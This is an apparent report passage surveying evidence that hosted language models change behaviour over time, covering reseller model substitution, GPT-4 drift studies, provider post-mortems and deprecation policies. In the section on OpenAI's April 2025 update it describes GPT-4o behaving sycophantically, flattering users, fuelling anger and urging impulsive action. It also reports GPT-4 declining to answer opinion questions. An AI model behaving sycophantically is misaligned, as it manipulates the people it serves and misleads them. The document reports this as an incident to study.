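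The strongest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Many customers of these services live in countries where the official ones are unavailable. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed an identity check with LLMmap, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84%, while all three resellers' versions scored about 37%.

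Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed identity check supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it. Their results also can't be applied to ordinary hosts, because they excluded documented services such as Azure and OpenRouter.

Cai and colleagues consider a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that can prove which code and weights it is running, the most promising remedy. In their test with Llama 3 8B, it reduced the server's output by about 3% when handling 64 requests at once, and by 15% with one request at a time. The provider has to agree to offer it, and customers have to trust the chip's maker. A customer could compare the hash of an open-weight model's running weights with that of the published file. A closed model has no published file, but the customer could still check whether the hash had changed since last week.

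## Tracking task scores over days, weeks and months

Researchers check whether a model has become better or worse at a job by giving it the same tasks at intervals and scoring the answers. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt, recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks in monthly and daily rounds. Most of the changes it found were below 5%, but a better-known study from the same year reported far larger ones.

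### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, at a temperature of 0.1. The table shows some results from the paper's revised edition.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
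| Wrote code that passed after removal of any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answered opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered multi-step questions correctly through LangChain, an agent framework | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The prime test covered 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and the prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average. The June version did not follow the instruction and wrote about four, usually just "no". Because it called almost every number not prime, it was right about half the time, roughly as often as guessing would be. While GPT-4's accuracy fell, GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

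On the opinion questions, which came from public polls, the June version of GPT-4 mostly declined to answer, saying it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed between runs, so most of the 27% came from differences between the versions.

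### The critics' replies

The paper's first edition used only prime numbers to test whether models could identify primes, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts the headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could really test for primes and that only the default guess had changed.

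The revised edition, which added 500 composites, supports this only in part. A March version that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%, not 84%. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right too. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of composites in that range have such a factor. The March version apparently identified composites with small factors, such as 9,175, which is divisible by 5, but not products of two large primes. The June version no longer distinguished even the easy composites from primes, at least with this prompt.

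Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots. A developer who had pinned the March snapshot would still have been using it in June, although OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months at the time. The study therefore shows how much an update can change, but not whether a snapshot changes while its name stays the same.

Their third objection was that the testing site had rejected the June version's programs as invalid Python because of added formatting. The model put three backquotes, which chat apps use to display code neatly, before and after each program. Without the extra text, the June version passed more problems than the March one had, though with only 50 problems the gain could be partly luck. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

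Scores also often rise or fall by a lot between generations of open-weight models. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared 40 pairs of neighbouring generations on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8 percentage points on average, and the newer model did worse in nearly half of the pairs.

### Why a formatting change still breaks a pipeline

A person reading the June version's code would hardly notice the backquotes, but a program that passes the code straight to Python would fail every time. If the model behind the invoice pipeline started wrapping its JSON in the same marks, the parser would reject every answer and every invoice would go to the clerk, even though the model still read the totals as accurately as before.

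That failure is at least obvious. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, the prompt asked for a yes or no answer in square brackets. The March version followed the instruction 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, because it capitalised the first letter. A program that looks for "[yes]" and counts anything else as a no would have recorded nearly every yes from the June version as a no, without reporting an error.

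An update can also fix a formatting problem. The March version of GPT-4 scored only 1.2% through LangChain, partly because its answers weren't in the format the framework required. In one case it correctly answered that two people were both Democrats, but LangChain couldn't parse the text and returned an error. Anyone who had written a workaround for the March version would have had to check whether it still worked with the June one.

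Developers can now avoid many of these problems by restricting the output to a JSON format or by removing stray marks before parsing. Neither helps when the model declines to answer, as GPT-4 did with the opinion questions. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become less capable, and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He still asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without release notes.

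A longer record can show how abrupt such a change is. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting a material's band gap, which governs how well it conducts electricity. The typical error size shifted by nearly half a unit in a single day, which the paper traces to a change of endpoint on 20 November 2024. The paper calls the update undocumented but cites an OpenAI document for it.

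### One physics problem, every three hours

None of these comparisons can show whether a pinned snapshot's performance changes over time. To test this, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, asked gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They kept the prompts and settings fixed, with the temperature at 1.

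The question came from the German Physics Olympiad. It describes four ways of wiring two batteries and two bulbs and makes a statement about how long the bulbs will last in each case. Only the last statement is true. The model got 0.25 points for each statement it judged correctly, so picking only the last statement scored 1 and picking only the second scored 0.5. Tschisgale and Wulff collected 6,930 answers and averaged the scores in each group of ten. A technical fault left a gap of about a day, which they filled with the overall average, for a total of 702 time points.

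The scores showed no steady rise or fall over the three months. Tschisgale and Wulff then looked for rhythms with a *Fourier analysis*, which treats a series as a sum of waves and measures the strength, or *power*, of the wave at each frequency. Six frequencies stood out. One matched a weekly cycle. None fell at exactly once a day, but some lay just above and below it. A daily rhythm produces this pattern if its shape changes over the week. Together, the six frequencies accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages. The combined wave moved the score by about 14 points on a 100-point scale and peaked at around nine in the morning in Germany.

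Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that server load may be the cause. At nine in the morning in Germany, most North Americans are asleep, so the provider may have spare capacity and no need for shortcuts such as sending requests to a quantised copy of the model. They call this speculation and note that such an old snapshot may run on dedicated machines.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that requests to hosted open-weight models were lowest between six and eight in the morning and highest between three and four in the afternoon. The best-understood way that load affects answers is by changing the batch size, which changes rounding, but this effect is too weak to explain a 14-point swing. In the maths tests by Xin and colleagues, very different loads changed accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

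### Does a rhythm explain a fifth of the variance?

Even if nothing about the service changed, averages of ten answers would vary, because each answer involves chance. The scores of single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If the answers were independent, chance alone would give the averages this variance:

0.260² / 10 ≈ 0.0068

The variance that Tschisgale and Wulff actually observed can be worked out from their results. The powers of the six peaks add up to about 0.0014, and they make up 20.3% of the total:

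0.0014 / 0.203 ≈ 0.0069

The two figures are almost equal, so chance could account for nearly all the variation. If a rhythm had contributed a fifth of the variance on top of chance, the total would have been above 0.008. Rounding in the published powers could shift the total somewhat, but not enough to bring it to that level.

The study's method of picking peaks could produce such a result from noise. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times and counted a frequency as significant if its power was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, so each frequency had a 5% chance of passing in pure noise. Their settings give 87 frequencies, so about four should pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass roughly a quarter of the time. The paper doesn't mention any correction for testing so many.

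Only tall peaks pass the 95% threshold, so their combined share of the variance looks large even when there is no rhythm. With the scaling the paper describes, the power at one frequency in pure noise averages about 1.7% of the total variance. (The 87 powers add up to more than 100% because the method also counts part of each wave at neighbouring frequencies.) Noise peaks that pass the threshold average about 3.4%, so six of them add up to about 20%. The 14-point swing is built from the paper's six peaks, so it is no more certain than they are.

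These rough calculations from summary figures don't prove that the rhythm is absent, but the 20% figure is unproven until someone reports a better test. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data and code, so anyone can run one by shuffling the answers, repeating the whole procedure on each shuffled series, including the choice of peaks, and counting how often the peaks "explain" 20.3% or more. If that happens often, the finding is probably noise.

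Other evidence suggests that timing has a much smaller effect. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran nine benchmarks on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of the variance in whether an answer was correct, and the day of the week less than 0.04%. These figures are for single answers, whereas the 20% in the physics study is for averages of ten, which vary much less. For single answers, the physics figure would be about 2%, still many times larger. The comparison is rough because some of the variance in Wang and colleagues' data comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the physics study had only one question.

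Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading any measurement over at least a full week, ideally with ten answers every hour, or 1,680 a week. A team comparing two models can get most of the benefit with less testing by running both at the same times.

### Two studies of the same snapshot

The log probability audit by Chauvin and colleagues also tracked gpt-4o-2024-08-06, during some of the same months, and detected no change. This is compatible with the physics study, because the audit's day-long windows would have hidden a daily rhythm. A weekly rhythm would have shown up as differences between days, but these were probably too small to pass the audit's threshold.

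However, the audit sampled every hour, so researchers could use its raw responses to test the load explanation directly. If OpenAI had sent requests to a quantised copy at busy times, the log probabilities would differ between busy and quiet hours. Sorting them by hour of the day would show any such difference without the noise of randomly sampled answers.

Neither study found lasting drift. Tschisgale and Wulff found no steady change in the physics scores over the three months, and a change of about three points would probably have been visible despite the noise. Chauvin and colleagues found no sudden jump. Results from one question and one short prompt can't rule out changes elsewhere, but they are some of the best outside evidence that a hosted snapshot stayed the same for months.

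### Political answers

Most other long-running studies ask models about politics, where a small shift in a widely used model could reach millions of readers. Unlike a changed answer to the physics question, a changed answer about politics may just reflect the news.

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers depended on the course of the campaign from those whose answers should have stayed roughly constant. A change in the second group probably meant that the model or its safeguards had changed. They found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts, some of which coincided with announced updates while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions.

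*Changing Tunes*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. These shifts often coincided with new releases, so for users of a pinned snapshot they are a sign of what the next upgrade may bring rather than evidence that the snapshot is drifting.

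In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues propose a standard procedure for repeating such measurements and apply it to GPT models. They argue that a single test of political bias may be out of date by the time anyone reads the results. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues for daily or weekly monitoring, but concedes that sustaining it across many topics and models is costly and complex.

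### Thirty days in the chat apps

The most detailed recent record comes from consumer apps. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 actions by American presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). Each configuration rated the actions twice in a row every day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The back-to-back runs measure run-to-run variation, so any larger difference between days must have another source.

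| Pair of ratings compared | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62, but about 1.0 for Mistral |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88, but 0.38 for two settings of Claude Opus 5 |

Vasilyev changed the order of the 40 items each day but kept it the same for both runs on a given day. Ratings from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than ratings from the same day, probably because of the new order rather than any change in the services. For every chatbot except Mistral, the next 24 days added only another 0.06 to 0.14 points. A researcher who ran each prompt once a day could not have separated these effects.

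Mistral's larger figure came mostly from a single change on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app, a migration described in its release notes. The main signs in the interface were a renamed privacy mode and, a day later, a missing "Think" option. The comments accompanying the ratings grew from about 31 characters to 90, and the model's stated confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. The new system's ratings were also closer to those of the other chatbots.

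Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour changed temporarily in September. Vasilyev asked the model every day when its training data ended. It normally answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it gave a neutral rating of zero about twice as often. Its usual answer and style returned for one day in the middle of this period. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but these changed along with its behaviour, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

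The third case showed up only in the ratings. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings at both effort settings Vasilyev tested. The share of zeros, normally no more than 2.5%, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other. This ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and the cause is unknown. Vasilyev picked out the five days after seeing the data, which can make a chance cluster look meaningful. But when he compared all days before the release with all days after it, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

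A weekly test would have caught the Sonnet episode at most once, and that result would have looked like an outlier. A monthly test could easily have missed both Claude episodes.

These findings apply to the apps and may not hold for pinned snapshots in an API, where providers make firmer promises. When Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to the apps and the API within seconds of each other, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Copying the apps' system prompts and settings into API requests did not reliably close the gap. A company whose staff paste invoices into a chat app would therefore have to test the app itself.

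## Incident reports from the providers

After some faults, the company that runs a hosted model publishes a *post-mortem*, an account of what went wrong and how its engineers fixed it. These reports can explain changes that outside tests only detect. They are also the best public evidence of which layers fail, and therefore of when pinning a version helps.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

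In August 2025, a growing number of users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the company's serving stack.

One fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share rose after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

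Agents were especially exposed because they send so many requests. If the service had routed each request independently, 97% of 20-step jobs run in that worst hour would have had at least one misrouted step. In practice, once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to receive the follow-ups too, so the fault would have reached fewer than 97% of these jobs but could have affected nearly every step of the ones it did reach.

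Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

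The history of the remaining fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the likeliest token when the temperature was zero. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so several chips have to calculate the likeliest tokens together. Some steps of that calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and their results differed on which token ranked highest. When a model read an invoice date, for example, the software could have picked "March" even though the model had rated "April" likelier.

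Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a mismatch in precision. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took the workaround out, without knowing that it had also been hiding a deeper fault. The servers used a fast approximate method to find the likeliest tokens, and at certain batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. To fix it, Anthropic switched to an exact method, which changed the models' behaviour slightly, and warned that a few customers might need to retune their top-p setting.

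Anthropic had run benchmarks and tried changes on small groups of users first, but it gives several reasons why this wasn't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely moved. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing.

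A pinned snapshot would not have prevented any of this, because the faulty servers were running the right model. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status log for the incident, lists the API among the affected services. Customers' exposure depended more on where they bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and neither platform had the other two faults. A team with a pinned local model would have avoided all three, though self-run servers have their own faults, such as the template error that broke Kimi K2's tool calls in vLLM.

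### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the next wave of complaints to three separate changes in the harness. The changes affected Claude Code, Anthropic's Cowork product and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. Developers who called Claude through the API from their own harness were unaffected.

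On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks, and the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality. It explained the change in a dialog box and, after complaints, made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

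On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume an old session. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model still had a record of its earlier actions, but less and less of the reasoning behind them.

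Suppose an invoice agent built on the Agent SDK had matched an invoice to a credit note, then waited two hours for a clerk's approval. When it resumed, it would have lost its reasons for choosing that credit note, and after each further step it would have lost the reasons for the step before. Claude Code users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also stopped the service from reusing stored computation, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast.

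The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's staff, who use Claude Code daily. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

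The last change added two sentences to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, the company instructed it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During its investigation, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

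Anthropic promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version.

A developer using the Agent SDK could have named the same model in every request from March to April and still had all three problems. Running open weights locally wouldn't prevent such problems if the harness around them updates itself. Since Anthropic shipped its fixes in numbered releases, pinning the harness version would probably have given some protection, and anyone who had set the effort level explicitly would have avoided the change to the default.

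### When the company changes the model

Pinning works best against a deliberate change of model, such as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI rolled out the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April, when 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

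OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the *reward signals*, the scores that training uses to make some answers more likely than others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

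OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped to cause the problem. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update.

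OpenAI describes this as an update to ChatGPT, so a developer who called a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API should not have noticed a change.

An update that works as intended can also cause problems for workflows. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI changed the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, the version that answers without a separate reasoning stage. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports that the new version was more measured and put the most important information first when people asked for advice or instructions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "not a huge change". In the API, the update went to everyone using the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest. If a company used a program to remove the opening pleasantries from emails the model drafted, the program might have started removing the main point instead.

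Those developers had no obvious way to keep the old version. When GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, TestingCatalog listed dated snapshots for the standard and Pro models but only the alias for Instant. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, three weeks after the change of tone. OpenAI concedes in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that problems of tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks.

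### Faults with little or no explanation

Most incidents get a few lines on a status page. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI reported degraded performance for GPT-6.1 Sol in three API services (Chat Completions, Responses and Batch) and said it was investigating "a potential issue" (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026). By the next day, Pingoru, a site that tracks other companies' status pages, had listed the incident as "minor" (*Degraded Performace on ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Neither notice gives a cause, an end time or the share of requests affected. The nature of the fault is also uncertain, because status pages use "degraded performance" for slow or failed responses as well as for worse answers.

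The same model had degraded two weeks earlier, on 13 October, in Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode (Pingoru, *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode*, 2026). The two incidents may or may not be related.

OpenAI disclosed a little more in May 2026. According to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), the company began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse on 15 May, applied a fix about eight hours later and closed the incident on 17 May. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a less reliable secondary source, quotes the head of Codex as saying that the team had fixed two issues, but adds that OpenAI never said what they were.

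Some of these short notices describe problems that matter a great deal for a pipeline. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra gave some customers incomplete or malformed responses, including through the API, for about ten and a half hours on 14 August 2026. This incident, too, was classed as minor. The invoice program's checks would have caught broken JSON and sent those invoices to the clerk. But responses could also include "unexpected content", and the checks might have missed this inside a valid field such as the supplier's name.

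OpenAI explains outages more fully than declines in answer quality. When paying ChatGPT users got errors on 10 February 2026, OpenAI published the cause (too little capacity for GPT-5.2), the start and end times to the minute, and the steps its engineers took. Outages are also easier to explain because a server can count failed requests, whereas somebody has to judge whether an answer has got worse.

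### User complaints as evidence

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating users' reports of problems with Claude Code, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced them. It published the causes seven weeks after the first of the changes responsible. Some users felt "gaslit" by its initial response, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

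Stella Laurenzo made the most careful complaint, based on an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun editing code sooner, with less research beforehand, and reasoning less deeply. InfoQ notes that these symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later gave, although the company's report does not confirm every detail.

Complaints were less reliable for identifying the cause. Willison (2026) points out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves did not cause the problems. But users can know better than the company how people work. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open at the time and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones.

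The timing of complaints can also be informative. In 2025 they jumped on 29 August, the day Anthropic's change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the three weeks before that, when the problem affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual level of complaints. Some of those early ones were probably about something else.

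In August 2026, ChatGPT users noticed that the technical data sent with each answer named two models. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user yuanzhe007 posted the record of a request from 23 August. The request was for GPT-5.6 Thinking, but the much smaller GPT-5.5-mini answered, with no notice on screen. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user said the interface still showed the model as 5.6 Sol.

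According to a forum user's *August 26 Update*, OpenAI then confirmed that a fault had sent about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini and said it had fixed the problem. The same post lists 20 other problems, from uploaded files that ChatGPT wrongly reported as missing to a sidebar that wouldn't open. The user avoided blaming them all on one cause, and OpenAI's confirmation of the routing fault is little evidence for the other reports.

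Repeated runs also help find the source of a problem. In *Regression*, a developer reports that GPT-5.5 often wrote its opening reply twice. The developer ran the same prompt and code 30 times on each of several models, and only GPT-5.5 had the problem. The bills showed that the model was generating the second copy, since a normal opening used 77 to 93 tokens and a doubled one used about 130 to 258.

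*All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, by Phoebe2, is one of the weaker reports. It relies mainly on the model's answers about its own name and training cutoff. Such answers are weak evidence unless the model's behaviour changes at the same time, as Claude Sonnet 5's did in September 2026.

InfoQ gives too much weight to one complaint of this weaker kind. A Reddit user claimed that Anthropic's length limit was still in the system prompt after the company said it had removed it, and wrote a script to counteract the limit. InfoQ treats the reported improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the improvement is one person's impression, and the script also countered several other instructions.

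People's expectations and habits also change. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* recalls that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that the company denied making significant changes after release. Someone who comes to trust a coding agent may give it harder tasks and longer sessions, and the agent will then fail more often even if it hasn't changed.

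Users may see a model's answers change for more than one reason in the same month. A ChatGPT user who thought GPT-5.6 Sol had changed in August 2026 might have noticed the routing fault or the announced update of 6 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls the old and new versions "July" and "August" to tell them apart. A burst of complaints is a good reason for a team to rerun its own tests, but it is poor evidence of how many requests are affected, because satisfied users rarely post.

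### What the companies leave out

Companies choose which faults to write about. The detailed reports from Anthropic and OpenAI all followed widespread public complaints, mostly from people using chat apps and coding agents. A fault that makes a model misread a few more invoices each day wouldn't draw such complaints, and the provider might never find it. So the published cases can't show how common faults are. They also can't show which provider is more reliable, since a company that explains its failures at length looks worse than one that posts a brief notice.

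Outsiders also can't check the figures. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic wrote on its status page that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true for most of the period, but eight days later the company reported that the share had reached 16% in the worst hour, which customers were unlikely to have guessed from the earlier statement.

Statements about motive are harder still to verify. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet it had lowered Claude Code's default effort even though it knew results would be slightly worse. Anthropic can fairly call that a product decision, since it told users and let them switch back. The distinction would have mattered little to a team whose agent started making more mistakes on 4 March.

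The idle sessions caused a similar dispute. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to save itself money and was using speed as an excuse. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied to such criticism that resuming a very long session after an hour could use up a large part of a user's allowance. Both motives could have played a part.

Anthropic's report leaves out a problem that customers care about. Reddit users pointed out that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that this is visible only in detailed logs. One commenter warned that in an automated pipeline, the resulting drop in quality might go unnoticed until several tasks later.

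The reports are more convincing where they embarrass the company, because it had little to gain from the admission. OpenAI admitted that it overruled its testers' doubts, and Anthropic admitted that a bug passed every review.

### The cases compared

The table compares the main incidents, including the one with GPT-6.1 Sol, for which the status notices give no cause. "Yes" in the last column means only that a team running its own model would have avoided that fault.

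| Case | What changed | Who was affected | How long | Why testing missed it | Would a pinned snapshot have avoided it? | Would a pinned local model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude misrouting, 2025 | Serving stack: some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 users, including API customers | 5 August to 4 September, longer on some platforms | Noisy tests that did not run continuously on live servers | No | Yes |
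| Claude stray text, 2025 | Serving stack: misconfigured TPU servers | Users of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service | 25 August to 2 September | No check for unexpected characters | No | Yes |
| Claude token selection, 2025 | Serving stack: new code exposed a compiler fault | Haiku 3.5 users, possibly some on Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | It depended on batch size, and a workaround had hidden it | No | Yes |
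| Claude Code effort, 2026 | Harness: lower default | Users of Claude Code, Cowork and the Agent SDK | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | No, but an explicit setting would have | Only with a pinned harness |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, 2026 | Harness: caching bug | Users of the same products who resumed idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | It needed an idle session, and another change hid it | No | Only with a pinned harness |
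| Claude Code length limit, 2026 | Harness: system prompt | Users of the same products | 16 to 20 April | The first set of tests was too narrow | No | Only with a pinned harness |
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | Weights | ChatGPT users | 24 to 29 April | No test for sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled testers' doubts | Yes, through the API | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Instant tone, 2026 | Model behind an alias | ChatGPT users and developers using the alias | From 10 February | OpenAI intended the change | Yes, but OpenAI listed none for Instant at launch | Yes |
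| GPT-5.6 misrouting, 2026 | Routing to a smaller model | About 3% of Pro and Thinking turns in ChatGPT | Several days in late August, by users' accounts | Not explained | Probably, through the API | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 2026 | Not explained | API customers | From 27 October, end not given | Not explained | Unknown | Yes |

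## Retirement schedules and what teams do about them

A pinned snapshot lasts only until the provider retires it. The invoice company then has to move to another model, even if the old one still reads its invoices well. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that Anthropic retires models because it needs the capacity for new ones. It also concedes that retirements force customers to migrate and cut researchers off from models they are still studying.

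### What the providers promise

| Provider | Does it say a snapshot is fixed? | Notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, sometimes two weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | Yes | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | It "usually" doesn't change | At least two weeks for previews, no stated minimum for stable models | They fail or go to a newer model |
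| Microsoft Azure | Yes | Retirement date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | They fail or go to a newer model, depending on the deployment and its settings |

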